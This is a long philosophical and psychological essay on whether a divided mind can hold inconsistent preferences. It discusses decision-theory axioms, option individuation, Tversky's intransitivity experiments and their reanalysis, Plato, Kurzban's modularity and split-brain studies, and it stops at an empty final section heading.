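# Can a mind made of parts have inconsistent preferences?

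## The dispute and the terms it uses

Preferences are inconsistent when they break a rule of consistency. The usual example is a circle, in which somebody prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Economists and decision theorists, who study how a chooser ought to choose, generally regard such a circle as a fault in whoever holds it. Their rules assume that a single chooser holds all the preferences. Many people doubt that a human mind is a single chooser and think of it as having parts that want different things. If they are right, it is no longer obvious who is at fault when preferences form a circle, or whether the circle is a fault at all.

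In *You are not too "irrational" to know your preferences* (November 2024), a therapist who writes under the name Daystar Eld says that speaking of "inconsistent preferences" makes sense only for people who presume that they are "a monolithic entity" or believe that their parts must all agree all the time. Eld thinks both beliefs badly misunderstand how human brains work. The essay draws on thirteen years of practice, including five with clients from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, two overlapping groups whose members try to reason well and do good efficiently.

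The remark is an aside in Eld's essay, which criticizes people who use the word "irrational" to shame others out of what they want. In the opening example, Ash spots an ice cream shop on the way home from dinner and wants to stop. Bryce objects that ice cream may add weight and shorten life, and that the money could buy malaria nets. Ash still wants the ice cream, and Bryce calls that stupid. Yet Bryce has found no mistake. Beliefs can be false and actions can fail to serve a person's goals, but a want is a feeling, like hunger. Anyone who calls another person irrational must therefore show that they understand that person's goals and know something the person doesn't about why the action won't achieve them.

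Eld concedes that preferences may sometimes be contradictory, that people need not endorse acting on all of them, and that inconsistent actions are irrational when they defeat the person's own aims. In a quarrel over the dishes, for example, wanting a partner to wash up sometimes, even one who earns five times as much, has nothing to do with rationality. Insisting that a partner who will not wash up cannot be in love expresses a belief, which may be false, and a person who gives an ultimatum based on it may lose something they value more than clean plates. The most charitable reading of the aside is that clashing preferences are not a fault in the person who has them, since Eld's concessions rule out the claim that preferences never clash.

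A commenter on the essay agreed that the mind has parts but rejected the essay's conclusion. The commenter wrote that humans cannot bring all their parts into agreement, but that the notion of inconsistency still makes sense for an entity made of parts. Such an entity would take an inconsistency as a sign of a problem, as people tend to do, even if nobody can fix it. Eld takes the word "inconsistency" as a judgment on a person, while the commenter means something closer to a symptom.

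The same commenter gave the example of a smoker whose craving includes a prediction that smoking a cigarette will be a good thing to do, which is false by everything the smoker knows. Another commenter replied that the prediction is quite accurate in the short term, since the smoker will feel better after the cigarette and regret it later. If so, checking the facts does not resolve the conflict, because both predictions are true.

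### Desires and preferences

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "preference", which Eld uses interchangeably with "want", though the two should be kept separate. A desire, or want, is a pull towards or away from something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes it by its typical effects on how a person acts, feels and thinks. If Nora desires tea, for example, she will usually make herself a cup, and will feel the urge to do so if she has to wait. Opposite desires can coexist, as when Ash wants the ice cream and also wants not to gain weight.

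A preference is a ranking of one option above another, all things considered, by whoever or whatever holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preference from desire on the grounds that preference is comparative, since one can desire a single thing but can only prefer it to something else. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* (2023), adds that preferences as economists understand them are total, meaning that they take into account everything the chooser considers relevant. His example is Bonnie, who would enjoy an evening with her friends but stays at home because she has promised to babysit. In ordinary speech, Bonnie preferred to go out but did her duty instead. An economist would say that her promise led her to prefer staying at home. Here, what ordinary speech calls her preference is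 a desire, and her preference is her final ranking.

Once desires are distinguished from preferences, much of what Eld says is right about desires. The economists' rules of consistency apply to rankings, so two opposing desires do not violate them. Hausman agrees only partly about preferences. Yolanda's preference for blueberries over strawberries cannot be appraised on its own. But if she also prefers cherries to blueberries, she ought to prefer cherries to strawberries. Economists' theory does not even condemn Peter for preferring a side dish of mouse droppings to one of carrots, unless he also prefers being healthy to being ill. On this account, the criticism applies to the set of preferences, and a person can reasonably defend each preference in an inconsistent set.

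### The rules and what they make possible

Two rules do most of the work. Write A ≽ B for "the chooser finds A at least as good as B". The chooser strictly prefers A to B when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent when both hold. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), turned round so that the better option comes first, the rules are:

- Completeness: for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
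- Transitivity: for any options A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

In Hausman's illustration, someone whose preferences obey both can write the options on lined paper, with better ones higher up and equally good ones on the same line. A utility function represents the same ranking with numbers, giving higher numbers to more preferred options. If Jill prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 1. They show only the order of her preferences, not how much pleasure each drink gives her, and utility is not a further good that she pursues besides the drinks.

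For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. (Infinite sets need a further technical condition.) Preferences that match a numerical ranking must be complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. Conversely, if preferences are complete and transitive, we can score each option by counting the options it is at least as good as, including itself. If A is at least as good as B, transitivity implies that every option counted in B's score is also counted in A's, so A's score is at least as high. If A is strictly better than B, A's score is higher, because A counts toward its own score but not B's. Completeness ensures that at least one option in every pair is at least as good as the other, so the scores rank every pair correctly.

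An observer can then describe the chooser as always picking the available option with the highest number. Formally, "unified agent" means only this, which is less than the phrase suggests. The theorem applies to a ranking regardless of what produced it, so a committee with a complete and transitive ranking also has a utility function, even if its members disagree.

A cycle breaks transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer of Christmas ornaments with three boxes, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, the other two colours look equally good to her. No numbers fit these preferences, because box 1 would need a higher number than box 2, box 2 than box 3, and box 3 than box 1.

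Incomplete preferences have gaps, which are pairs of options where the chooser neither prefers one nor ranks them as equal. A school-leaver might be unable to say whether she would rather study law or music. If she valued them equally, a small grant towards law would make her prefer law. If she still cannot say after being offered the grant, her preferences have a gap. Some gaps close with more thought or knowledge, but others may never close because the options have merits the person cannot measure on one scale.

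Incomplete preferences are much weaker grounds for complaint than cyclic ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the judgements a person has but does not require a judgement about every pair of options. Most decision theorists ask only that a person could fill the gaps without breaking the other rules, especially transitivity. Failing to reach a judgement about a pair is not a contradiction, so a critic who alleges inconsistency should say which rule is at issue.

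A preference reversal over time is a different kind of inconsistency. On Sunday evening a man prefers running at six the next morning to sleeping until eight. When the alarm rings, he prefers to sleep, though he has learned nothing new. Hausman imagines Margaret, who prefers strawberry ice cream to coffee ice cream until she reads that strawberry ice cream has caused an outbreak of *E. coli*. If she switches, she, unlike the man, is simply responding to news. The man's Sunday and Monday rankings may each be complete and transitive. The conflict appears only when someone compares the two rankings and attributes both to one chooser.

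### How divided a mind might be

"Parts" can mean several things, and the case against the charge of inconsistency depends heavily on which.

In the weakest sense, a divided mind is one chooser with competing desires. For example, an architect's client weighs cost, looks, fire safety and sustainability, each of which alone would favour a different design. Philosophers call the ranking by each consideration a partial preference, and often treat partial preferences as reasons for liking one option or another. But a single client chooses the building. If the client's overall ranking puts design A above B, B above C, and C above A, a critic can still call it inconsistent, even though the considerations compete.

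A mind might also consist of semi-independent systems, which learn and drive behaviour partly on their own. One commenter on Eld's essay described wants as the output of "taste boxes" that change with experience. A person may dislike a strange flavour of ice cream at first but come to enjoy it after trying it a few times, or after noticing that admired friends eat it, without being persuaded by any argument. The smoker is another example if craving and considered judgement come from different processes, each of which can determine whether the smoker reaches for a cigarette. The smoker's preference may then depend on which process is in control when somebody asks.

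Finally, the parts may be agents themselves, with their own beliefs and preferences, able to bargain or work against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tradition, going back to Plato and Bishop Butler, of comparing conflict within a person to conflict between citizens of a state. In the exchange about smoking, one commenter suggested that a rational decision might be the one a person would reach if their short-term and long-term preferences could see each other's points. This suggestion treats the preferences as something like agents. If minds are divided to this degree, a conflict between two parts may be no more inconsistent than a disagreement between two diners who want different dishes.

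Eld's remark holds only if the last description, or something near it, is true, while competing desires are enough to explain the ice cream and the dishes. Long experience as a therapist is decent evidence that people are not monoliths. It is much weaker evidence about which of the three descriptions is true, and Eld cites no study that would decide between them.

The remark's reasoning also has a gap, because a whole can have a consistent ranking while its parts disagree. A couple may want different holidays and still settle on a joint order of destinations that they stick to, and Bonnie can wish to go out and still rank the evening at home first. The remark offers only two ways for "inconsistent preferences" to make sense: the person is monolithic, or the parts must always agree. The commenter can reject both and still ask for consistency in the whole. Whether that position holds up depends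 on whether a divided person has preferences as a whole, and on what goes wrong when those preferences are inconsistent.

Anyone judging a charge of inconsistency should first ask the critic which rule the preferences break, since the critic has often found only two conflicting desires. If the preferences do break a rule, the judge should establish whether they belong to one subject, several parts, or the same person at different times. Where parts are involved, the judge also has to look at how they reach a decision together, because the same parts may produce a steady ranking under one procedure and a cycle or a deadlock under another. The judge should then assess how much the inconsistency harms the person, by the standard of what the person cares about rather than what the critic thinks they should care about. Some inconsistencies will remain because the person cannot remove them or would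 lose too much by trying, and the judge must still decide what follows from them, including which part's preference the person should act on.

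## Checking whether the preferences contradict each other

Once a critic has named a rule, someone has to check whether the preferences break it, and often they don't. The critic may have mistaken a desire for a preference, or used one name for two different options. The critic may also have built a cycle from answers that the person gave on separate occasions and never considered together.

### Opposite desires

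Another commenter on Eld's essay argued that desires can be inconsistent in the same way as beliefs, and that it is irrational to want both x and not-x to be true, just as it is to believe both.

Desires can conflict without any of them being wrong, unlike beliefs that contradict each other. If a farmer believes that it will rain on Saturday and also that it won't, one of her beliefs is false. But she can want rain for her barley and a dry day for the village fair without making a mistake, though the weather will disappoint her in one respect. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses a similar case from the philosopher Philip Pettit. John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend time with him. He desires the outing for some of its properties and does not desire it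 for others. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *The Concept of a Genuine Preference* (2008), describes Gertrude, who prefers chocolate ice cream to coffee for its sweetness and coffee to chocolate for its texture, and neither comparison determines which she will order.

For overall preferences, the commenter is right by definition. Strictly preferring x to not-x excludes strictly preferring not-x to x, so no single ranking can contain both. A critic can therefore ask what the person would settle on, all things considered. If Ash settles on the ice cream, the wish not to gain weight is a desire that was outweighed. If Ash has no answer, the preferences may be incomplete, which is not a contradiction.

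The commenter also proposed a formal rule for desires. Let P(A) be how likely a person thinks A is, and U(A) how much the person would like A to be true. If A and B cannot both be true, the rule makes the value of "A or B" an average of their two values, weighted by how likely each is:

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] ÷ P(A or B)

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a version of decision theory around this rule in the 1960s. Suppose a dinner guest thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a friend will bring cake, which the guest values at 10, and a 0.3 chance that the friend will bring fruit, which the guest values at 0. Otherwise there will be no dessert. The sum in square brackets is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 2. The chance of cake or fruit is 0.5, so "cake or fruit" must be worth 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. This makes sense because a guest who learns that the friend is bringing one of the two should think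 cake 40% likely, and 40% of 10 is 4.

A guest who values the news at 7 and keeps the other numbers has made a mistake, but it could be in the probabilities as easily as in the desires. The rule also needs numbers that measure how strongly the guest wants each thing, whereas the utility numbers for Jill's drinks showed only her order of preference. Without such numbers, we can still apply a weaker requirement, that a guest who prefers cake to fruit must not rank "cake or fruit" above cake or below fruit.

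The rule supports the commenter about x and not-x only if "wanting" means an overall judgement. One of the two must be true, so P(x or not-x) is 1, and the value of "x or not-x" is a weighted average of the values of x and not-x. Learning that "x or not-x" is true tells a person nothing, so it has the same value as things as they stand. If wanting something means valuing it above things as they stand, nobody can consistently want both x and not-x, because an average cannot be lower than both of the values being averaged.

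But each of Ash's desires can have its own scale. Suppose Ash thinks there is a 50% chance of stopping for ice cream. For taste, stopping is worth 6 and not stopping −6. For health, stopping is worth −4 and not stopping 4. Both pairs average zero, as the rule requires if the status quo is worth zero. Adding the scales gives 2 for stopping and −2 for not stopping, which also average zero. So Ash's two opposite desires and overall preference all follow the rule.

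The commenter's other example was weakness of will, in which someone wants to procrastinate but does not want to have that desire. These desires do not contradict each other either, since one is about work and the other is about a desire. Wanting to procrastinate may still defeat the person's aims, but that is an objection to the desire's effects rather than its consistency.

### How finely to describe the options

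A standard warning about cyclic preferences describes a woman who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. One forum writer pointed out that the same trips, at the same expense, would make perfect sense if she lived in Berkeley, worked in San Francisco and liked to spend weekends in San Jose.

The second woman has no cycle because "being in San Francisco" is several options under one name. She prefers it to San Jose on a Tuesday morning, when she has work to do, but not on a Saturday. An observer who sees only the taxi rides cannot tell which woman is inside. The writer found the same difficulty with food, where no sharp line separates people who indulge on some days and hold back on others from people caught in a cycle of dieting, overeating and fasting. The writer thought we need to know what preferences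 people want to have before we can draw one. For instance, the writer's favourite film changes with mood, but the writer wants to keep the mood changes and so does not count them as a fault.

The same item can be a different option depending on the alternative offered with it. Mamou retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which a host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps the one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. These choices form a cycle if the options are just pieces of fruit, but not if "taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one" counts as a separate option.

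The philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, which Filipović (2024) examines at length in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, works the same way. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. If we split "home" into two options, his ranking no longer forms a cycle. From best to worst, it is: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice.

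Unfortunately, the same trick removes every cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B", which ranks above B, and "A when the alternative is C", which ranks below C. If any difference may separate two options, the transitivity rule excludes no preferences. Filipović illustrates the danger with Herb, an investor whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is available. Splitting "Fiat" in two removes his cycle as easily as splitting "home" removed Maurice's.

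Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier, and whether a difference qualifies depends on whether it makes an outcome better or worse. If it really is cowardly to stay at home after refusing the mountains, Maurice has a justifier. Herb has none, because a Fiat share pays the same whichever share he turned down, so his preferences still form a cycle.

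Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes a moderate follower of David Hume as someone who holds that no preference is irrational by itself but some sets of preferences are. Hausman's treatment of the berries and the mouse droppings fits that description. Broome argues that this position is unstable, because to find a fault in a set, a critic must first decide that certain differences don't matter and that a person ought to be indifferent between options that differ only in those ways. That amounts to judging a single preference irrational.

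Filipović objects that nobody can say which differences are justifiers without making substantive judgements of value. Suppose Maurice would be bothered less by looking cowardly than by feeling silly if he stayed at home and watched a documentary about the mountains he had refused to climb. Whether this feeling distinguishes two outcomes depends on whether it is a good enough reason, and it is hard to see why it should count if Herb's hatred doesn't. Broome would need a list of permitted feelings. Maurice might also ask what he would gain from a standard of rationality that required him to ignore something he cares about.

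The philosopher James Dreier tried to do without such a list by asking about choices that nobody can face. If Maurice ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, he must also rank home without cowardice above mountaineering. He can never face that last choice, because refusing the mountains makes staying at home cowardly, but he can imagine it. If he would still pick the mountains, his preferences really do form a cycle. Filipović replies that Herb could pass this test by giving suitable answers to every imaginary question. Mamou proposes that a description should include everything the chooser finds relevant before anyone applies the rules, but Herb finds the neighbouring share relevant too. Filipović would rather keep the rough descriptions and give up transitivity as a universal requirement, so that Maurice has a cycle but is still reasonable.

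Herb is a bigger problem for a general theory of rationality than for someone judging a particular charge of inconsistency. If he wants only a higher return, then by his own standard it doesn't matter which share he turned down, and a critic can say so without relying on any other values. If he also cares about which share he turned down, his taste is odd but his preferences don't form a cycle. In practice, people may invent a difference between the options after someone points out the cycle. A critic can reduce this risk by asking them what they care about before they compare the options, and by checking whether the same concern affects their other choices. If someone dreads cowardice, for example, there should be some sign of it in choices that don't involve mountains.

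### Whether the chooser remembers

Even when the options are well described, three pairwise choices form a preference cycle only if they are part of a single ranking. In Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* (2008), a man named Rex compares three options in pairs, which we can call tea, coffee and juice. He picks tea over coffee, then coffee over juice, and then, having forgotten both answers, juice over tea. His answers form a circle, but Piper denies that he has ranked the three options, because ranking them would mean placing each in relation to the other two, and Rex had only two in view at any time.

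When Piper's Horace picks tea over coffee and then coffee over juice, we normally assume that he remembers the first answer while giving the second, so we combine the two into one ranking. We don't conclude that he changed his mind about coffee, although it lost the first comparison and won the second. If he really liked an option best at one moment and least at the next, Piper would say that he had no genuine preference about it. Piper's Clyde changes all his priorities from moment to moment without being able to tell that he has. His preferences have no consistency over time, even though they never violate transitivity.

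So a critic who combines a forgetful person's answers into a cycle has found that the person's preferences shift, but he created the cycle himself. Piper makes a similar point about Winifred in a footnote. If Winifred forgets the third drink each time she compares two, she can sensibly call the winner of each pair the better one. Her answers contradict each other only if we insist that she was ranking all three.

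In *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* (2014), Piper goes further and argues that cycles can arise only over time. A job candidate, Mr. S, prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. If the head of department offers him all three at once, the one he picks is his favourite.

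This argument assumes that we learn people's preferences from their choices. If preferences are rankings, Mr. S could have all three comparisons in mind at once and recite them. But a critic who has only his choices as evidence needs a reason to believe he still held to the first comparison when he made the last. Memory is one such reason, and stability is another. If Rex forgot everything and still gave the same three answers every week for a year, it would be wrong to call his preferences "shifting".

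### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky, in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), set out to produce cycles of this stable kind. He began with a sensible-looking rule of thumb. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows test scores are imprecise, so she picks the applicant with the higher score only if the scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. The differences she ignores between applicants with similar scores can add up to one she doesn't ignore, and then her choices form a cycle.

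Tversky built five gambles to exploit the rule:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so participants could not calculate the average winnings. Tversky expected some of them to overlook the small differences in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the bigger prize, but to choose e over a because e's chance of winning was visibly better.

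Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who leaned towards this pattern. They came once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in all, mixed with pairs of other gambles that made earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Tversky counted a participant as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By that standard six of the eight had cycles, and he judged five of the six statistically significant. The first participant chose a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but also chose e over a 17 times.

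Most of the earlier excuses fail here. The participants were choosing whole gambles for money, so they were not just reporting a liking for big prizes. None is recorded as saying that gamble a became a different thing when it appeared beside e. The excuse about memory is harder to rule out, because Tversky deliberately made their choices hard to recall, and Piper could say that they never ranked the five gambles together. But over five weeks their choices followed a pattern that Tversky had predicted, and one participant described the rule in an interview afterwards. He took the higher prize when the difference between two gambles was small and the better chance of winning when it was big. When asked whether this might lead to cycles, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

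In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants, and many of their choices again formed cycles. Tversky showed one student a record of his choices, and the student answered, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." When he heard the rule of thumb explained, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

### The statistical challenge

The stronger challenge came from Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, who questioned in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) what it means to choose something 15 times out of 20. They imagine a student who regularly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking is transitive on any given day. Only when the student combines the days do her choices form a cycle by Tversky's standard: she picks the alumni centre over the library, the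 library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether participants could have had some transitive ranking at every moment, even if it changed between moments. Write P(x,y) for how often someone chooses x over y. If every momentary ranking is transitive, then for any three options:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

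Whenever the person ranks x above y and y above z, they also rank x above z. So if each of the first two rankings holds 90% of the time, both must hold together at least 80% of the time, and the person must choose x over z at least that often. The adviser's figures give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the maximum allowed.

Tversky's first participant exceeded the limit. This person chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time, so should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time, but did so only 15% of the time. However, the participant made only 20 choices per pair, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that chance could easily account for all of this person's departures from the limit together. Six of the eight participants exceeded the limit somewhere, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin, even though Tversky had picked all eight for their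 tendency to cycle. Iverson and Falmagne had already found in 1985 that only one of the violations of Tversky's own standard was significant under a corrected statistical test.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using prizes adjusted for inflation and the same 20 choices per pair. One student significantly exceeded the limit, and did so again with a second set of cash gambles. No student did so with gambles for gift certificates. Ranyard and Taylor note in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* that early replications supported Tversky, but *Risky decision making* (2016) lists two attempts besides Regenwetter and colleagues' that failed to reproduce his pattern.

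These results suggest that stable cycles are rare, even with gambles designed to produce them, and that a few circular choices are poor evidence of one. A person who makes such choices may instead have several consistent rankings and act on different ones at different times. But the results do not prove that Tversky's participants had transitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of cyclic rankings might fit the same data, and the rule that one participant described would produce cycles.

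## The argument that only a single subject can be inconsistent

Even if a critic gets past these difficulties and finds preferences that really do conflict, anyone who thinks of the mind as divided can reply that no single subject holds all of them. Two diners who want different dishes are not inconsistent, and perhaps a person who can't decide between two dishes is, in effect, two subjects with different preferences.

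Eld's aside hints at this defence without spelling it out. In full, it goes:

1. Preferences are inconsistent only if one subject holds all of them.
2. In a divided mind, different parts hold the preferences that conflict.
3. The mind contains no further subject, besides the parts, that holds them all.
4. So no subject in a divided mind has inconsistent preferences.

A subject here is anything that can hold a preference, such as a person, a part of a person or possibly a committee.

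The conclusion also requires each part to be consistent on its own, since otherwise a cycle could lie inside a single part. A defender could respond by dividing any inconsistent part again. Herb the investor would then have three parts, each holding one of the three preferences in his cycle. Dividing the chooser removes every cycle as easily as dividing the options did. So the defence needs evidence for the parts besides the conflict they are supposed to excuse.

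### Plato's principle of opposites

The inference from conflict to parts is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates argues that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. If we find such opposites in a mind, he concludes, the mind must contain more than one thing. He considers two possible counterexamples. A man who stands on one spot while moving his hands and head seems to be both at rest and in motion, but Socrates replies that part of him is at rest and part of him is moving. A spinning top seems to be at rest and in motion as a whole, but Socrates replies that it is at rest with respect to its axis, which does not tilt, and in motion with respect to its circumference.

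He then turns to people who are thirsty but refuse to drink. Thirst pulls them towards the cup, so whatever pulls them back must be something else. Socrates calls it reason, the part that calculates, and he calls the part that thirsts appetite. Plato adds a third part, spirit, with a story about Leontius, who passed some executed bodies outside the walls of Athens. He wanted to look at them but was also repelled. He covered his head for a while, then gave in, ran up to the corpses and told his eyes to take their fill. Socrates concludes that anger can oppose appetite, so the two must be distinct. Anger is also distinct from reason, because small children have plenty of anger but hardly any reason.

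This reasoning supports the claim that different parts hold the conflicting attitudes, but they may be parts only in a very thin sense, as the axis of a top is part of the top but can't be removed from it. A thirsty man who refuses foul water may be one man who wants the water because it is wet and refuses it because it will make him ill, much as John wanted to go to the cinema for some reasons and not for others. Plato tries to answer this objection by insisting that thirst is simply for drink, not for good or cold drink. But the man can still refuse the water because of one feature while being attracted to it because of another. He then has competing desires, which a single chooser can have.

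Plato also draws a different moral from his divided soul. A just person, he writes, has brought the parts into harmony and become "one man instead of many". He describes injustice as a civil war among the parts, which harms the soul as disease harms the body. He thinks reason ought to rule because it looks after the whole. Plato would therefore accept that different parts hold the conflicting preferences, but he would still consider the conflict a problem for the whole person, even if each part's own preferences are clear.

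### Kurzban's modules

The psychologist Robert Kurzban gives the argument its modern form in *Why everyone (else) is a hypocrite* (2010). He defends the view that the mind consists of modules, specialized systems that natural selection has shaped for particular jobs. According to a review in Times Higher Education, he compares them to tools. The handle of a screwdriver can bang in a nail, but a hammer does it better, and neither will drill a hole. Specialized systems can also work in parallel, while a general-purpose mind would have to gather and weigh everything it knew before acting.

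Kurzban uses this picture to explain a puzzle from the economist Steven Landsburg, who wondered why people put locks on their refrigerators at night. A single chooser who would rather not snack can leave the door shut for nothing, and one who would rather snack gains nothing from a lock. Kurzban's answer is that different modules are at work. Our ancestors often went hungry, so it paid them to eat sweet and fatty food whenever they found it, and the modules that push us to do so respond to cues such as hunger. Other modules learn about health. The two sets have little contact, and the cues of the moment determine which gets its way. A person can therefore buy a lock after dinner and curse it at midnight. (The after-dinner person and the midnight person might also count as different holders simply because they exist at different times, which is a separate argument.)

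Kurzban thinks philosophers worry about contradictions in the mind only because they assume it is unitary. He makes fun of a chapter on self-deception in which two subsystems of one person believe different things. The chapter rejects one description of the case because "the person cannot, of course, be both" subsystems, and Kurzban finds the "of course" especially funny. But his joke does not support the argument that nothing is inconsistent. If a person *can* be both subsystems, then a single subject, the person, holds both beliefs.

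Elsewhere Kurzban is more radical. The summary on the web page for *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* says that there is no "I", only a contentious "we", and that this undermines scientific theories that require a self with consistent preferences. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had written that if a community of computers lives in his head, somebody had better be in charge, and it had better be him. In an excerpt published in 2011, Kurzban replies that he doesn't really know what Fodor means by "somebody", "in charge" or "me". He suspects that the modules we are conscious of do relatively little of the mind's work. We see a table, for instance, without experiencing any of the computation that turns light on the retina into the sight of a table. The conscious modules may seem to run everything only because they are the only ones whose activity we experience.

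This is a good reason to doubt that people know how they reach their decisions, but a weaker reason to doubt that they have preferences. Kurzban himself does not consistently doubt that they do. In a short essay, *Hypocrisy*, he writes that a person's actions have several causes, so they are bound to be inconsistent over time. He adds that we can still hold people accountable for hypocrisy, though we should not be surprised by it. This is close to the opposite of saying that a divided mind cannot be inconsistent, because calling the actions inconsistent with one another makes sense only if they are in some way the actions of one person.

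### Split-brain patients

The most dramatic evidence for two subjects in one head comes from patients with severe epilepsy whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres connecting the brain's two halves. Each hemisphere receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mostly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere produces speech. In the classic experiments, which began in the 1960s, patients looked straight ahead while a picture appeared on their left. They said they had seen nothing, then picked out the pictured object with their left hand.

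*Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers from both sides of the current dispute, describes a patient named Joe. When the word "Texas" appeared on his left, his left hand drew a cowboy hat, and he could not say why. In another experiment, Joe guessed aloud at a number shown on his left while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him, until he got it right. This looks like two people playing a guessing game, but Joe may have known the number all along and had trouble finding the word for it.

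These experiments concern what the hemispheres know, but the argument requires parts with different preferences. Alien hand syndrome is a closer match. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* (2023) describes patients who know what they want to wear but find one hand reaching for something else. These patients regard the hand as a misbehaving limb and do not report a second personality. De Haan and colleagues mention only anecdotes of odd behaviour from soon after surgery. Otherwise, split-brain patients behave normally and report feeling unchanged.

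Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, challenged the classic findings themselves. They tested two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. As expected, the patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But wherever something appeared in view, they could report that it had appeared and where, and they identified it well above chance. They did equally well whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud, even when they were confident of having seen it. Pinto and colleagues concluded that cutting the corpus callosum divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

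Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that the hemispheres might be signalling to each other. One hemisphere could make a slight movement of the eyes or a facial muscle, and the other could learn to read it, especially if there were only a few possible answers. Two subjects could then produce behaviour that looked unified. In a study of one patient, *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), the patient was very poor at matching things on the left with things on the right, though he was confident he was doing well. He could combine the two sides when the task forced him to work slowly and deliberately, step by step, so his brain had evidently kept some way of bringing the information together.

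The newest evidence favours the classic picture. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum and one, known as BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. In one test, the experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who then had to indicate the same spot on that hand or the matching spot on the other hand. The numbers of correct answers were:

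| Patient | Corpus callosum | Same hand | Other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| TJ | cut completely | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| NR | cut completely | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| LJ | cut completely | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | about 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

TJ also insisted that she felt nothing when the experimenters put an object in her left hand, although she could accurately locate touches on that hand. When she tried to copy patterns with coloured cubes, her right hand could not arrange even four of them into a square, and she said that something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then copied most of the patterns quickly and correctly.

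Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unified responses that Pinto's team had reported. But some of their results rest on limited data. The patient NR named three of the five objects placed in his left hand, which the researchers counted as a failure because it fell just short of statistical significance. They also stopped some tests early to spare the patients frustration. Gazzaniga and Volz, who had proposed the signalling explanation, were among the researchers. The three patients had their operations between six months and three years before the tests, so they had less time to adapt than many of the patients in earlier studies.

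De Haan and colleagues judged in 2020 that the evidence could not show whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two. They also proposed a test that bears more directly on preferences. A patient would silently choose one of four options by imagining a particular activity, and researchers would use brain imaging to read a choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two choices were unrelated, it would be hard to maintain that one subject had made both.

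Even a clear finding of two subjects would apply only to a brain that a surgeon had cut. BT's case is more relevant to intact brains. The researchers expected his remaining centimetre of connecting tissue to let his hemispheres share what he saw but not what he felt with his hands, yet six years after the operation he did well on every test they gave him. If so little tissue is enough to join two hemispheres, it would be rash to treat those in an intact brain as separate subjects.

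### Brain systems for now and later

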